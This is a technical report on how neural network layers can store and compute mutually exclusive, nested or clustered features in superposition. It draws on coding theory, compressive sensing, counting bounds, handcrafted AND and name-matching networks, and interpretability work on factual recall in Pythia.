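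Barron and Joseph chose exclusive sections for their codes because these are simpler to build and analyze. They note that allowing any subset of the same size would give as many messages from a dictionary about e times smaller. In the example, about 8,300 unconstrained features would match the 20,000 grouped ones. Barron and Joseph presumably don't value the extra combinations they give up very highly, which fits the small saving in bits.

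Three conditions limit what carries over to a neural network. First, the sections must be large. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20, a sufficient size is the number of sections raised to the power 2.6, or about 160,000 members each for 100 sections. Groups such as languages or months are much smaller. Second, the proof allows a small fraction of sections to be decoded incorrectly. Barron and Joseph correct these errors with a second code that uses only some of the possible combinations, but this correction isn't available in a network, where the data determine which combinations occur. Third, the receiver's search is impractical, since the example has 10⁶⁰ combinations to compare.

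Joseph and Barron (2012), in *Fast Sparse Superposition Codes have Exponentially Small Error Probability*, replaced the search with a procedure that looks more like a network:

- Take the inner product of the received vector with every vector in the dictionary, and accept those above a threshold.
- Subtract the accepted vectors from the received one.
- Repeat with what remains. The number of rounds is of order log B, where B is the size of a section.

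The threshold is high enough that almost no wrong vectors pass, so the first round finds only some of the right ones. Subtracting these removes their interference and makes the rest easier to find. If all the vectors have equal power, this works up to a rate of ½P/(P + σ²) nats per dimension (a nat is 1.44 bits). At a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 that is 0.68 bits per dimension, so the example would need about 295 dimensions instead of 100. Joseph and Barron reach capacity by giving the sections different amounts of power, so that the decoder finds the strong ones first. In a network, this would mean that some groups of features have longer direction vectors than others.

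Rush, Greig and Venkataramanan (2015), in *Capacity-achieving Sparse Superposition Codes via Approximate Message Passing Decoding*, also reach capacity with suitably chosen powers and an iterative decoder whose running time is proportional to the number of entries in the dictionary. *Sparse Superposition Codes with Binomial Dictionary are Capacity-Achieving with Maximum Likelihood Decoding* (2025) proves a similar result for dictionaries whose entries take only a few discrete values instead of Gaussian ones, though with an exhaustive decoder.

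### Trees and blocks

The codes assume that each feature is either on or off. *Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues, 2008) treats features that can take any real value. Compressive sensing recovers a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a much smaller number of weighted sums. The sums correspond to the layer's activations, and the nonzero entries to active features. The paper defines a structured sparsity model as a list of the sets of entries that may be nonzero together, which is the same as an admissible set.

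They rely on a theorem by Blumensath and Davies about random matrices. To preserve the length of every admissible vector to within a tolerance δ, the number of dimensions has to exceed a constant times

ln(2 × number of admissible sets) + k ln(12/δ),

plus a term for the probability of failure. The first part is the count of active sets. The second is there because the k active features also have values, and it remains even if only one set is admissible. With 20 of 20,000 features on and δ = 0.1, the second part is about 96. The first is 156 if any set can occur, 139 for exclusive groups and at most 23 for a tree with two children per feature. By this formula, exclusivity saves about 7% of the dimensions and the tree more than half.

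The number of dimensions needed also grows at different rates. Exclusive groups still need on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions, as unconstrained features do. Binary trees need on the order of k, regardless of m. Blocks of J features, with K of N blocks on, need on the order of JK + K log(N/K), instead of the JK log(N/K) needed without the block structure.

Baraniuk and colleagues study trees that come from signals rather than concepts. A wavelet transform describes a signal by how much it changes at each position and scale. A sudden jump gives a large value at a fine scale and at the coarser scales above it, so the large values form a connected tree with the coarsest scale at its root. In a simulation, a decoder that used the tree structure recovered signals of 1,024 values almost perfectly from 3k measurements, while the standard decoder needed 5k. Each time the signal's length doubled,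 the standard decoder needed about k more measurements, and the tree-based decoder needed no more.

In one example, the signal had 4,096 values, all zero except for six blocks of 64. From 960 measurements, the block-based decoder recovered the signal, but the standard decoder produced nonzero values where the signal was zero and shrank the real ones.

Baraniuk and colleagues also show that if a signal is close to the assumed structure, the error grows by at most a bounded factor. For arbitrary signals, the number of measurements must rise again to order k log(m/k). A layer can therefore tolerate an occasional unexpected feature, but it can't keep the saving in dimensions if the structure is often wrong.

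The result depends on the tree being binary, but a concept such as "animal" may have hundreds of children. With b children per feature, naming a set can take up to about log₂(eb) bits per active feature, so if b is close to m/k, the tree may save less than exclusivity does. For 20 active features and 1,000 children per feature, naming a set can take up to about 210 bits, compared with 199 for exclusive groups.

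### Reading with a single threshold

These results all assume a decoder that searches through combinations or works in several rounds. A neuron in the next layer can only compute one weighted sum, add a bias and apply a nonlinear function. A layer may therefore hold information that the next layer can't read, which is an objection to all the savings above.

The choice of decoder matters even with two features in one neuron. Shi and colleagues compare decoders by the share of a feature's variance that they recover. If one feature adds 1 to the neuron and the other subtracts 1, a ReLU on the neuron's value recovers the first feature and a ReLU on its negative recovers the second, with errors only when both features are on. As independent features get rarer, these errors become negligible, but a linear decoder never recovers more than half the variance. If the features are mutually exclusive,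 the ReLU decoder is exact however common the features are. The most that a linear decoder can recover also rises, to 1/(2(1 − p)) for two features that each have probability p, and it reaches 1 when there is always exactly one feature on.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work out how much width linear reading needs when any k of m features can be on. They distinguish the vector a feature adds to the activations from its probe, the vector later neurons use to read it. By a classical result, a search-like decoder needs a width of order k log(m/k). If each feature must be readable by its probe on every input, a width of order k² log m is enough, and a width of at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary.

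The upper bound comes from random directions whose overlaps are all below ε/k. Even if k of them interfere in the same direction, the total error stays below ε. The lower bound has four steps:

- List the overlaps between every probe and every feature direction in an m × m matrix. Its rank is at most d, and its diagonal entries are close to 1.
- A theorem by Alon states that a matrix like this needs a high rank if all the other entries are small. If d is too small, then any group of m/(4k + 1) features includes a pair with an overlap above ε/k.
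- By Turán's theorem on graphs, some probe must then have such overlaps with at least 2k features.
- At least k of these overlaps have the same sign. Turning on those k features gives an error above ε.

The same bound holds for on/off features when each has its own threshold, as long as k is below √m. Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't help, because any increasing function leaves the order of the reads unchanged.

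The quadratic growth in width comes from requiring correct reads for every possible active set. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) shows that a width linear in k is enough if the reads only have to be right with high probability. With random directions, random active sets and a threshold of 0.5, the example with 20 of 20,000 features on would need about 1,600 dimensions for roughly one false alarm every 13 inputs. Garg and colleagues' construction, which guarantees correct reads for every set, would need about 63,000 dimensions, more than the 20,000 needed to give each feature its own neuron.

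A constraint among features can break the last step of the lower bound, because the k interfering features may not be able to occur together. For exclusive groups, the bound itself fails. With 20,000 features in 20 exclusive groups, each group can have its own ten neurons, which store the active member as a ten-digit binary number with digits +1 and −1. Ten digits are enough for 1,024 members. If the reads are scaled so that the active member reads 1, every other member reads at most 0.8, and a threshold of 0.9 separates them. The layer uses 200 neurons, and one threshold per feature reads all 20,000 features correctly on every admissible input.

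| How the next layer reads 20 active features out of 20,000 | Any 20 on | One on in each of 20 groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any decoder, two levels per neuron (lower limit) | 225 | 199 |
| One threshold each, random directions, rare errors allowed | about 1,600 | about 1,600 |
| One threshold each, correct on every admissible input | 20,000 (one neuron each) | 200 |

Exclusivity saves only 11% when the decoder is unlimited, but when each feature gets one threshold, it saves a factor of 100 over the simple layout of one neuron per feature. The random directions in the middle row save nothing because they ignore the groups. The 200-neuron layout is fragile because, if two members of a group are on at once, their digits add up, and the readout for a third member that resembles both can reach 1.6.

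The objection doesn't change the result for strict blocks either. Four active blocks out of 4,000 behave like four active features out of 4,000, and Garg and colleagues' construction then needs about 2,100 dimensions for a guarantee on every set. The result for nested features is less clear. Their count falls the most, but the proofs for trees use iterative decoders and don't show how close a single layer can get to them.

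A deep network could imitate an iterative decoder by using a few layers. But each round of Joseph and Barron's procedure compares the vector with all 20,000 dictionary entries, which would take 20,000 neurons unless the comparisons share neurons, and a layer that wide has no need for superposition. The network may not need to read every feature at once, though. Garg and colleagues point out that a next layer with d₂ neurons has only d₂ probes, so it can't extract every feature individually.

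For loose clusters, the choice of directions matters more than the count. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* notes that co-occurring features such as "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions, so that each raises the other's read when both are on. That helps with the usual combinations, but may make it hard to read "Christmas in July". Garg and colleagues show that suitable probes can tell features apart even if all the feature directions nearly coincide, because each probe only has to be nearly at right angles to the other features' directions. This requires longer vectors, however. If all the directions and probes have lengths close to 1, the directions of different features need to be nearly at right angles to each other.

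## How many functions a layer can store when features are constrained

Mutual exclusivity can let a layer represent more features with the same number of neurons. In the previous section's layout, 200 neurons kept 20,000 features readable because only one feature in each group was on at a time. To compute with those features, the layer also needs weights that specify which outputs it computes. Adler and Shavit's counting bound sets a minimum number of bits for those weights. A constraint among features lowers that minimum only if it makes some of the functions indistinguishable.

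### Counting the functions that still differ

Adler and Shavit's theorem covers any N functions that all differ from one another somewhere on the admissible inputs, and shows that almost all of them need parameter strings of at least log₂ N bits. If a constraint shrinks the admissible inputs to a smaller set A, functions that differ only outside A can share one parameter string, because they give the same output on every input the network will receive. Applying the theorem to one function from each group that agrees on all of A gives a minimum of log₂ N(A) bits, where N(A) is the number of such groups. This extension of their theorem and the worked numbers below are new to this report.

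This kind of argument cannot give a higher minimum, because Adler and Shavit allow any machine, including one that contains a numbered list of the N(A) functions and takes a function's number as its parameter string. That string needs only log₂ N(A) bits, rounded up, though a real network may need more.

For pairwise ANDs, N(A) depends on how many distinct ANDs remain under the constraint, which can leave some always off and make others duplicates. If B distinct ANDs remain and the layer computes far fewer than B of them in a fixed order, each output takes about log₂ B bits. A constraint therefore has to halve B to save one bit per output, and reduce B to its square root to halve the number of bits.

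### Exclusive, nested and clustered features

Suppose biographies have one feature for each of 1,000 birthplaces and one for each of 1,000 occupations, and each biography turns on one birthplace and one occupation. These 2,000 features form 1,999,000 pairs, but only 1,000,000 of them can be on together, because the other 999,000 join two birthplaces or two occupations. If the layer has to output 2,000 ANDs in a fixed order, specifying them takes about 41,900 bits without the constraint and 39,900 with it, or about one bit less per output. With one bit per weight and a single square weight matrix, the layer needs at least 200 neurons instead of 205.

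Among groups of equal size, two groups also save the most bits. With g equal groups, about one pair in g falls inside a group, so twenty groups of 100 leave 1,900,000 pairs that can be on and save only 0.07 bits per output. Uneven groups can save more. If one group has 1,990 members and the other has ten, only 19,900 pairs can be on, and the total falls to about 28,400 bits. If all 2,000 features form one group, no AND is ever on, so there is no choice of ANDs to store.

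A full binary tree of nested features, with the root at depth 0 and the leaves at depth 10, has 2,047 features and 2,094,081 pairs. In 18,434 of these pairs, fewer than 1%, one feature is an ancestor of the other, so their AND just repeats the lower feature. If siblings may be on together, every other pair has its own AND, and the nesting saves only about 23 bits out of 42,000. Binary trees gave the largest drop in storage for single features in the previous section, but they give almost none here.

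The result changes if siblings exclude each other, as dog and bird do. Two features on separate branches are then never on together, because they are exclusive siblings or descend from them. Every AND is therefore either always off or, when one feature is nested under the other, a copy of one of the 2,046 features. Each output needs at most 11 bits instead of 21, and the minimum width falls from 205 neurons to 149. This reduction comes from the siblings being exclusive.

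Strict clusters, whose features always fire together, save bits because they reduce the number of distinct features. If 2,000 features form 400 strict clusters of five, there are only 79,800 different ANDs between clusters, plus 400 within clusters that each equal the cluster itself. For clusters of size c, c² feature pairs give the same AND between two clusters, which saves about 2 log₂ c bits per output, or 4.6 bits for c = 5. Loose clusters save no bits as long as features such as "Christmas" and "December" can each be on without the other.

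| Constraint | ANDs that still differ | Bits for 2,000 ordered outputs | Neurons at one bit per weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, 2,000 features | 1,999,000 | 41,900 | 205 |
| 20 exclusive groups of 100 | 1,900,000 | 41,700 | 205 |
| Two exclusive groups of 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 39,900 | 200 |
| Exclusive groups of 1,990 and 10 | 19,900 | 28,400 | 169 |
| 400 strict clusters of five | 80,200 | 32,600 | 181 |
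| Binary tree of 2,047 features, siblings may co-occur | 2,077,693 | 42,000 | 205 |
| Same tree, siblings exclusive | 2,046 | at most 22,000 | 149 |

One bit per weight is a convention, and real networks seem to store a few bits per weight. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), transformers trained on random sequences of known information content memorized 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Moving from 16-bit to 32-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines this with an earlier estimate to give a range of 2 to 4 bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, the layer with two exclusive groups needs 106 neurons instead of 108, the same proportional saving as at one bit per weight.

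Neuron counts also depend on how many bits each weight can have. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) constructs a deep network that memorizes N samples with roughly √N parameters, but each parameter then has roughly √N bits. The total number of bits is no smaller, so the bit counts in the table depend less on weight precision than the widths do.

### Outputs in any order

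Almost half of the 41,900 bits specify the order of the outputs. Adler and Shavit's weaker bound for unordered outputs requires about 22,800 bits to choose 2,000 ANDs without the constraint and 20,800 with two exclusive groups. The saving is still one bit per output, but it is now 9% of the total instead of 5%. With strict clusters of five, 2,000 different ANDs require about 13,500 bits, 41% fewer than without the constraint.

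Exclusivity can save far more bits when the layer computes most of the ANDs that can turn on. Suppose it has to compute a million ANDs, all of which must be able to turn on. Without the constraint, choosing them from the 1,999,000 possible pairs takes about two million bits. If birthplaces exclude one another and so do occupations, only the million pairs of a birthplace and an occupation can turn on, so there is only one possible set and the unordered bound is zero. If order matters, ordering the outputs still takes 18.5 million bits, so exclusivity reduces the total by only about a tenth.

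Adler and Shavit caution that their sharper limits may overstate the constraints on tasks where order doesn't matter. A trained layer could be one such case if later layers adapt to its order.

### Look-up tables over exclusive inputs

An AND outputs 1 only when both of its features are on, but a look-up table returns an answer when a single feature is on. Suppose N features are mutually exclusive and the layer has to return a b-bit answer for each, with no rule connecting the answers. Each feature has 2ᵇ possible answers, so there are 2ᵇᴺ different tables, and the bound is N × b bits. Exclusivity doesn't reduce this count, because any two tables differ on some input with a single feature on, and all those inputs are still allowed.

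For example, a table that maps each of 1,000 birthplaces to one of 1,024 possible answers takes 10,000 bits, or 100 neurons at one bit per weight, but ten neurons with two levels each are enough to represent which birthplace is active. The earlier permutation of 1,000 language features, which takes about 8,530 bits, is also a table, but its answers must all be different.

Research on memorization supports the same count. *An Exponential Improvement on the Memorization Capacity of Deep Threshold Networks* (2021) shows that any algorithm that can memorize n arbitrary yes/no labels needs at least n bits to represent its models. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves an equivalent result for facts that link each of N keys to one of V values: any type of model needs on the order of N log V parameters if each parameter has a constant number of bits. The paper also constructs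 a one-hidden-layer network that stores N facts with on the order of N log N parameters when the key and value vectors are spread evenly in all directions. The network is less efficient when the vectors are crowded. The limit is therefore nearly reachable, even though the network receives only one key at a time.

The constant is known for the simplest case, a single d × d matrix that has to score the correct output for each of p inputs above the other p − 1 outputs. For random input and output vectors, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, find that the largest possible p satisfies p ln p = d²/2 as the layer grows. By this formula, 1,000 pairs need a width of about 118, or 13,800 weights, although the networks in their simulations stored somewhat more than predicted. In the large-layer limit, the matrix stores 0.72 bits per weight. Only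 one input is on at a time, so inputs don't interfere by being on together, but the matrix still has to keep p − 1 wrong answers below the right one for every input.

Tolerating errors lowers this limit more than exclusivity lowered the one for ANDs. In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) consider a table in which each entry has K equally likely answers and the error rate is D. The minimum storage per entry is log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1) bits, where h(D) is the number of bits needed to describe a yes/no event of probability D. With ten possible answers, an error-free table needs 3.32 bits per entry, and a table that is wrong one time in ten needs 2.54. They also taught random facts to the language model Qwen3-8B by training a small set of extra weights. With the number of extra weights fixed, the model's error on those facts rose as the number of facts increased.

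### When exclusivity lowers the limit

Exclusivity removes only the inputs that have two or more members of a group on. It lowers the counting bound when some functions differ only on those inputs. Permutations and look-up tables differ on inputs with one feature on, so exclusivity can't lower their limit. An AND of two features from the same group is never true, so exclusivity leaves fewer distinct two-feature ANDs, and the reduction is larger for ANDs of many features. For an AND over 20 features from 20 groups of 1,000, choosing the features is equivalent to choosing one active set, so exclusivity lowers the bound per output by 11%, the same as for storage.

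The exclusion rule also has to be exact. If even one catering contract containing a recipe is an allowed input, the AND of "recipe" and "contract" is no longer always off, and an error-free network has to store its place in the output, as it does for any AND that can be on. A million near-exclusive pairs with one exception each would restore the full bound.

### Functions that follow a rule

The counting bound assumes that a layer might have to compute any function in a class, but a trained network has to compute only one, and the features it needs may follow a pattern. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their theorem sets no minimum for a particular function, and that some functions have much shorter descriptions than others. The universal AND is an extreme case because it covers every pair, so there is no choice of pairs to store. Li and colleagues' width limits for computing all pairs at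 once come entirely from interference.

Exclusive groups can give a less extreme family of functions. Suppose a network has 20 groups of 1,000 features, and for any two groups it computes either all the ANDs between them or none. There are 190 pairs of groups, so 190 bits specify the choice, even though the layer may be computing up to 190 million ANDs. An arbitrary choice among the same ANDs could take up to 190 million bits. The saving comes much more from the regularity of the outputs than from the limits on which features can be on together.

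Short descriptions don't guarantee a small layer. The outputs still have to be readable, so interference determines the width once the counting bound becomes negligible. The layer also needs all its weights, even if a simple rule could generate them. In the toy model of *Compressed Computation*, training with the first layer frozen at random values produced a similar pattern of readouts, which suggests that the first layer need not store any information about the task.

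Facts can follow rules too. Wang and colleagues consider base facts that each determine the answers to c other questions through transformations the network has already learned, so only the base facts need storage. With 1,000 base facts, ten possible answers and ten derived questions each, an error-free network needs about 3,300 bits, compared with 33,200 to store all the derived answers separately. But many facts, such as people's birthplaces, can't be derived by a rule, so storing them still takes N × b bits. Exclusivity doesn't reduce the storage for these tables either.

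Adler and Shavit argue that the bound may also apply to language models, because an architecture has to accommodate whatever training data it is given. They imagine training the same architecture on every possible ordering of a text of r words. If sufficiently different orderings always produced sufficiently different functions, the parameters would need on the order of r log r bits. They don't prove this, and networks don't normally train on scrambled text, so the number of functions that the parameters have to distinguish in real training could be much smaller.

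Some apparent exceptions to the bound only store the information in a different part of the network. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer that memorizes R relations for N subjects, although the number of parameters in its attention and MLP layers grows only logarithmically in N. The facts are stored in the learned subject vectors, which have dimension of order R log N. Together, the N vectors contain on the order of N R log N numbers, which matches the counting bound for R arbitrary one-to-one tables. The MLP also worked on new sets of facts without retraining, as one would expect if it only selects among facts stored elsewhere.

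Trained models don't always learn the shortest description either. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to memorize the links of a graph. The models could store the links in a table, whose size grows with the number of links, or encode them in the positions of the nodes in space, which takes one number per node per dimension. The models tended to learn the positions, even when these were more complex than the table. For example, a table for a tree of 1,000 nodes would list 999 links, while positions in 20 dimensions would take 20,000 numbers.

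## How mutually exclusive categories share neurons

The counting bound sets a minimum on weights, but the number of neurons needed is a separate question. A layer needs neurons only to compute what a weighted sum of its inputs can't. Some functions that need a neuron when features can occur in any combination need none when the features are mutually exclusive.

### Functions that need no neuron

Each admissible on/off pattern can be written as a point, so an exclusive pair has the three points 00, 10 and 01. Points are affinely independent if none of them is a weighted average of the others, where the weights add up to 1 and may be negative. The corners of a triangle are affinely independent, but three points on a line or four points in a plane are not.

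If the admissible patterns are affinely independent, every function of the features is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. To prove this, we can write each pattern as a row of 0s and 1s with an extra 1 at the end. The patterns are affinely independent exactly when these longer rows are linearly independent. A linear system with linearly independent rows has a solution for any right-hand side, so some weights and a constant give every pattern the value that the function assigns to it.

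For the exclusive pair, the constant is f(00) and the weight on each feature is how much f changes when that feature turns on. The same method works for a group of g features with at most one on, which has g + 1 patterns. Chains of nested features also pass the test.

A free pair also allows 11, where both features are active. Since 00 + 11 = 10 + 01, any linear function (a weighted sum plus a constant) must satisfy f(00) + f(11) = f(10) + f(01). For AND, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0, so AND needs a neuron. All eight yes/no functions of an exclusive pair are linear, but only six of the sixteen for a free pair are (the two constants, each feature and its negation).

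A look-up table over one exclusive group therefore needs no neurons. The earlier table from 1,000 birthplaces to ten-bit answers is a matrix of 10,000 one-bit weights, exactly the minimum under the counting bound.

When each feature arrives as a separate number, every function of a set of mutually exclusive features is linear, up to a constant. In superposition, a linear read acts on the activation vectors instead. It can assign them arbitrary values only if they are affinely independent, and d dimensions hold at most d + 1 affinely independent points. In the triangle that represents French, German and Japanese with two neurons, the three vectors are affinely independent, so every function of the language is linear as long as exactly one language is on. If the empty input can occur too, its vector (0, 0) is the average of the other three, and no linear read can compute "some language is on".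 In the layout of Shi and colleagues that puts two features in one neuron, an exclusive pair produces the activations 1, 0 and −1. Three points in one dimension can't be affinely independent, so recovering both features takes a ReLU. If the two features are independent and each is on with probability p, this layout has an expected error of 2p², compared with p for a neuron that keeps only one feature.

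### A million ANDs between two groups

Suppose again that each biography activates one of 1,000 birthplace features and one of 1,000 occupation features. There are a million possible pairs, but a weighted sum of the 2,000 features has only 1,999 independent parameters, so almost any function that depends on the combination needs neurons.

Each neuron connects to a random half of the birthplaces and a random half of the occupations, with all weights 1 and a bias of −1. Its output is ReLU(a·x + b·y − 1), where x and y mark which birthplaces and occupations are active, and a and b are the neuron's weights. Only one birthplace and one occupation are active, so no other member of either group can interfere. Each of the two sums is therefore 0 or 1, and the neuron outputs 1 exactly when both active features are in its halves.

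To read "born in Lyon and a baker", average the neurons that are connected to both, which is about a quarter of them:

- For a baker from Lyon, all of these neurons output 1, so the read is exactly 1.
- For a teacher from Lyon, about half of them are also connected to "teacher", so the read is about 1/2.
- For a teacher from Oslo, the read is about 1/4.

A threshold of 3/4 separates the right pair from the wrong ones unless a wrong pair shares too many neurons with the right one. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value. If r neurons contribute to a read whose expected value is 1/2, the chance that it reaches 3/4 is at most e^(−r/8). Each of the million pairs has 1,998 others that share one member with it, which makes about two billion cases. Setting 2 × 10⁹ × e^(−r/8) equal to 1 gives r ≈ 171, and since only a quarter of the neurons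 contribute to any read, the layer needs about 690. Some pairs get fewer neurons than others, which raises the figure to about 720, while using exact binomial probabilities lowers it to a little over 600. Roughly 700 neurons is therefore a good estimate for a million ANDs.

However, this result is less impressive than it looks, because a similar one is possible without neurons. Adding the Lyon input to the baker input and halving the sum gives 1 if both are on, 1/2 if only one is on and 0 if neither is. Hänni and colleagues distinguish two kinds of linear representation. A feature is weakly represented if a threshold on some linear read separates the cases where it is on from those where it is off. It is ε-linearly represented if the read is always within ε of the correct 0 or 1. The two inputs already represent every AND weakly, and the average over neurons also represents them only weakly.

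A better read uses all the neurons. It adds the outputs of neurons connected to both "Lyon" and "baker" or to neither, subtracts the outputs of the rest, and multiplies the total by 4/n, where n is the number of neurons. When "Lyon" and "baker" are the active pair, the read is still about 1, because only neurons connected to both fire. For any other pair, the neurons that fire are equally likely to be added or subtracted, so the read is about 0, with a typical error of 2/√n.

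| Active pair | Half the sum of the two inputs | Average over shared neurons | Signed read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lyon, baker | 1 | 1 | about 1 |
| Lyon, teacher | 1/2 | about 1/2 | about 0 |
| Oslo, teacher | 0 | about 1/4 | about 0 |

About 800 neurons are enough for a threshold of 1/2 to separate every signed read correctly, and about 20,000 keep every error below 0.1. Using one neuron per pair would take a million neurons. Adding a third group and setting the bias to −2 gives three-way ANDs, as in Hänni and colleagues' extension to ANDs of many features. About 2,500 neurons are then enough to separate a billion triples. These are rough estimates rather than published results.

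### How much of this comes from exclusivity

The neurons are exact because none of them ever receives more than two active inputs. A neuron connected to a random half of 2,000 free features would be just as exact if any two of those features, but no more, could be on at once. Some limit of this kind seems unavoidable. According to Adler and Shavit, a single layer that computed pairwise ANDs with even slight superposition and no limit on the number of active features would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a standard assumption in complexity theory.

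Exclusivity matters more when many groups are active. With 20 groups of 1,000 features and one member on in each, a layer can give each of the 190 pairs of groups its own 800 neurons. It then computes 190 million ANDs with about 152,000 neurons, and no neuron has more than two active inputs. If any 20 of the 20,000 features could be on, they couldn't be divided into groups like this. Each neuron would have to read a small random subset, as in the universal AND construction, and a neuron that reads "French" and "recipe" would sometimes pick up a third or fourth active feature. Adding up the failure probabilities over all active sets gives about ten million neurons for the same threshold of 1/2. A layer with signed weights would probably need fewer, but separate blocks would still have an advantage because they have no interference from other groups.

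The width for the signed read across two groups grows as log m/ε², much more slowly than Hänni and colleagues' width for the universal AND, which is of order log⁸ m/ε² for a fixed number of active features. The two are hard to compare directly because the universal AND formula describes growth for very large m and leaves out constants. For 2,000 features, log⁸ m (with natural logarithms) is already about 11 million, while there are only two million pairs.

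This doesn't violate the counting bound, for the same reason as with the universal AND. The reads determine which ANDs are output, and here they have 800 entries for each of the million ANDs. If inputs and outputs also had to fit in the width of the layer, 800 neurons would be far too few, because an 800 × 800 matrix of one-bit weights holds only 640,000 bits, and specifying a million ANDs in a fixed order takes 18.5 million.

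### A network that recognizes famous names

One handcrafted network uses a more efficient version of the two-group idea. Given a first name and a last name from a list of eight athletes, it must detect whether both belong to the same person, as in "Babe Ruth" but not "Peyton Ruth".

The lemma shows that the network needs neurons because of mismatched names. If it only saw the eight real names, no two inputs would share a name, so the eight patterns would be affinely independent and any fact about the athletes, such as their sport, would be a weighted sum of the last-name inputs. But "Babe Ruth" and "Peyton Manning" use the same four names as "Babe Manning" and "Peyton Ruth", so any weighted sum gives both pairs the same total, while the correct totals are 2 for the real names and 0 for the mismatched ones.

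The network has six neurons. Each athlete has a different three-digit binary number. For each digit, one neuron connects to the first and last names of the four athletes whose digit is 1, and another connects to those of the four whose digit is 0. All weights are 1 and the bias is −1, so a neuron fires only when it is connected to both names in the input. The number of neurons that fire is therefore the number of digits on which the athlete with that first name and the athlete with that last name agree. All three digits agree only when they are the same person, which an output threshold of 2.5 detects. "Peyton Manning" scores 3, "Peyton Ruth" scores 2 and "Babe Jordan" scores 0.

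Doubling the number of athletes adds one digit and therefore two neurons. With four names, the network has four neurons, the same as one per person. With 64 names, it needs 12. Specifying one of the 64! ways to match first names with last names takes 296 bits, and the input weights have 12 × 128 = 1,536 entries, so the counting bound is easily satisfied here too. The relative margin shrinks as the network grows. For 64 names, a matching name scores 6 and the closest mismatch scores 5.

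The design depends on receiving only one first name. Suppose the first names of athletes 110 and 101 are on, together with the last name of athlete 111. The neuron for "first digit is 1" receives all three names and outputs 2, and two other neurons output 1 each. The total is 4, well above the threshold, even though no two of these names belong to the same person.

The network's designers then trained a six-neuron layer on the same task to see whether it would find this solution. Only a couple of its neurons did. The others formed pairs that fire on mismatched names and count against a match. Each first name has a different score, and the matching last name has the opposite score. For example, Babe might be +1 and Ruth −1, Peyton +2 and Manning −2. The scores of a matching name add up to zero, and those of a mismatched name do not. One neuron in the pair computes ReLU(s) and the other ReLU(−s),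 where s is the sum, so exactly one of them fires on any mismatch.

These two neurons can memorize any number of names, provided no first or last name belongs to two people. The information is stored in the precision of the weights, because 64 people need 64 distinct scores, or at least six bits each. This mechanism relies even more heavily on exclusivity. If "Michael" scores +3 and "Jordan" −3, then "Babe" (+1), "Peyton" (+2) and "Jordan" together sum to 0, and the network classifies them as a famous name.

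A separately trained pair of neurons learned the scoring mechanism reliably when the scores started out negative. From other starting points, it needed help, such as noise from small training batches. Once learned, the mechanism was fairly stable. Random changes of around 10% to the weights lowered its accuracy, but further training restored it. The scoring mechanism outputs only whether a name is famous, not whose name it is, which could matter in a larger network. The first mechanism keeps that information because each athlete turns on a different set of three neurons.

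### Factual recall in a language model

The same problem arises when a language model processes real names. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, investigates how Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, recalls which sport an athlete plays. The series covers 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

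At the last name's position, early attention layers add a vector for the first name to the vector for the last name. Five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons in total, then turn the sum into a linear representation of the athlete's sport. MLP layers apply neurons to each token position separately. Isolated from the rest of the model, these five layers recalled the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of names. Each position holds one token and has one token before it, so "this token is Jordan" and "this token is Duncan" are strictly exclusive, and so are the features for the previous token. This is the two-group setting, except that the inputs are in superposition.

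The team compared two hypotheses. The simpler one is close to the shared-neuron construction. Each neuron computes an AND of a first and a last name for some group of athletes, all the neurons work in parallel, and the sum of their outputs gives every fact about the athlete. In its third post, Google DeepMind tested three predictions of this hypothesis, and all three failed:

- If the neurons worked in parallel, cutting the connections between the five layers would do little harm. It made recall considerably worse, especially when the team cut the paths out of the first of the five.
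- If a neuron recognized Michael Jordan, it would matter equally for every fact about him. The team took nine facts and switched off one neuron at a time. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, apart from two facts that were both years.
- The neurons that pass the sport on to later layers should compute the AND themselves. For a typical one, only about 23% of the AND came from its own activation function. Earlier layers had already computed the rest.

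The third test used the non-linear excess, which is the neuron's average value for "Michael Jordan", minus its averages for names that match only one of the two parts, plus its average for names that match neither. This is f(11) − f(10) − f(01) + f(00), which is zero for every linear function by the lemma's equation for a free pair. The excess therefore measures exactly the part of a function that needs a neuron.

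The second hypothesis, which the team called hash and lookup, has two stages. The first few layers scramble each name into a vector nearly at right angles to the vectors for all other names, and the later layers look up the result. Scrambling helps because a neuron that reads the unscrambled sum of the first-name and last-name vectors and fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan must also fire for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, the same problem that makes "Peyton Ruth" hard.

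The evidence was mixed. The early layers broke up the linear structure, and each layer's output was 60% to 70% of the way to having none. But a pure scramble would treat all names alike, and the layers produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones. A linear probe's accuracy at reading the sport also rose steadily from layer to layer, with no sharp change where the lookup was supposed to begin. One neuron in the fourth of the five layers activated more for baseball players, and switching it off raised the model's loss on them from 0.167 to 0.284, but it also responded to "External Links" on Wikipedia pages. The team thought it had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the mechanism.

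Google DeepMind argued in its fourth post that this may be as far as the analysis can go. If nothing about a name predicts the sport, the layers have no useful general intermediate features to compute. On a finite list of names, each neuron is then a look-up table with one entry per name, and the output is a sum of these tables, with no simpler description to find. Google DeepMind acknowledged that real recall isn't pure memorization, since a last name alone gives better than chance accuracy and the cultural origin of a name may help too.

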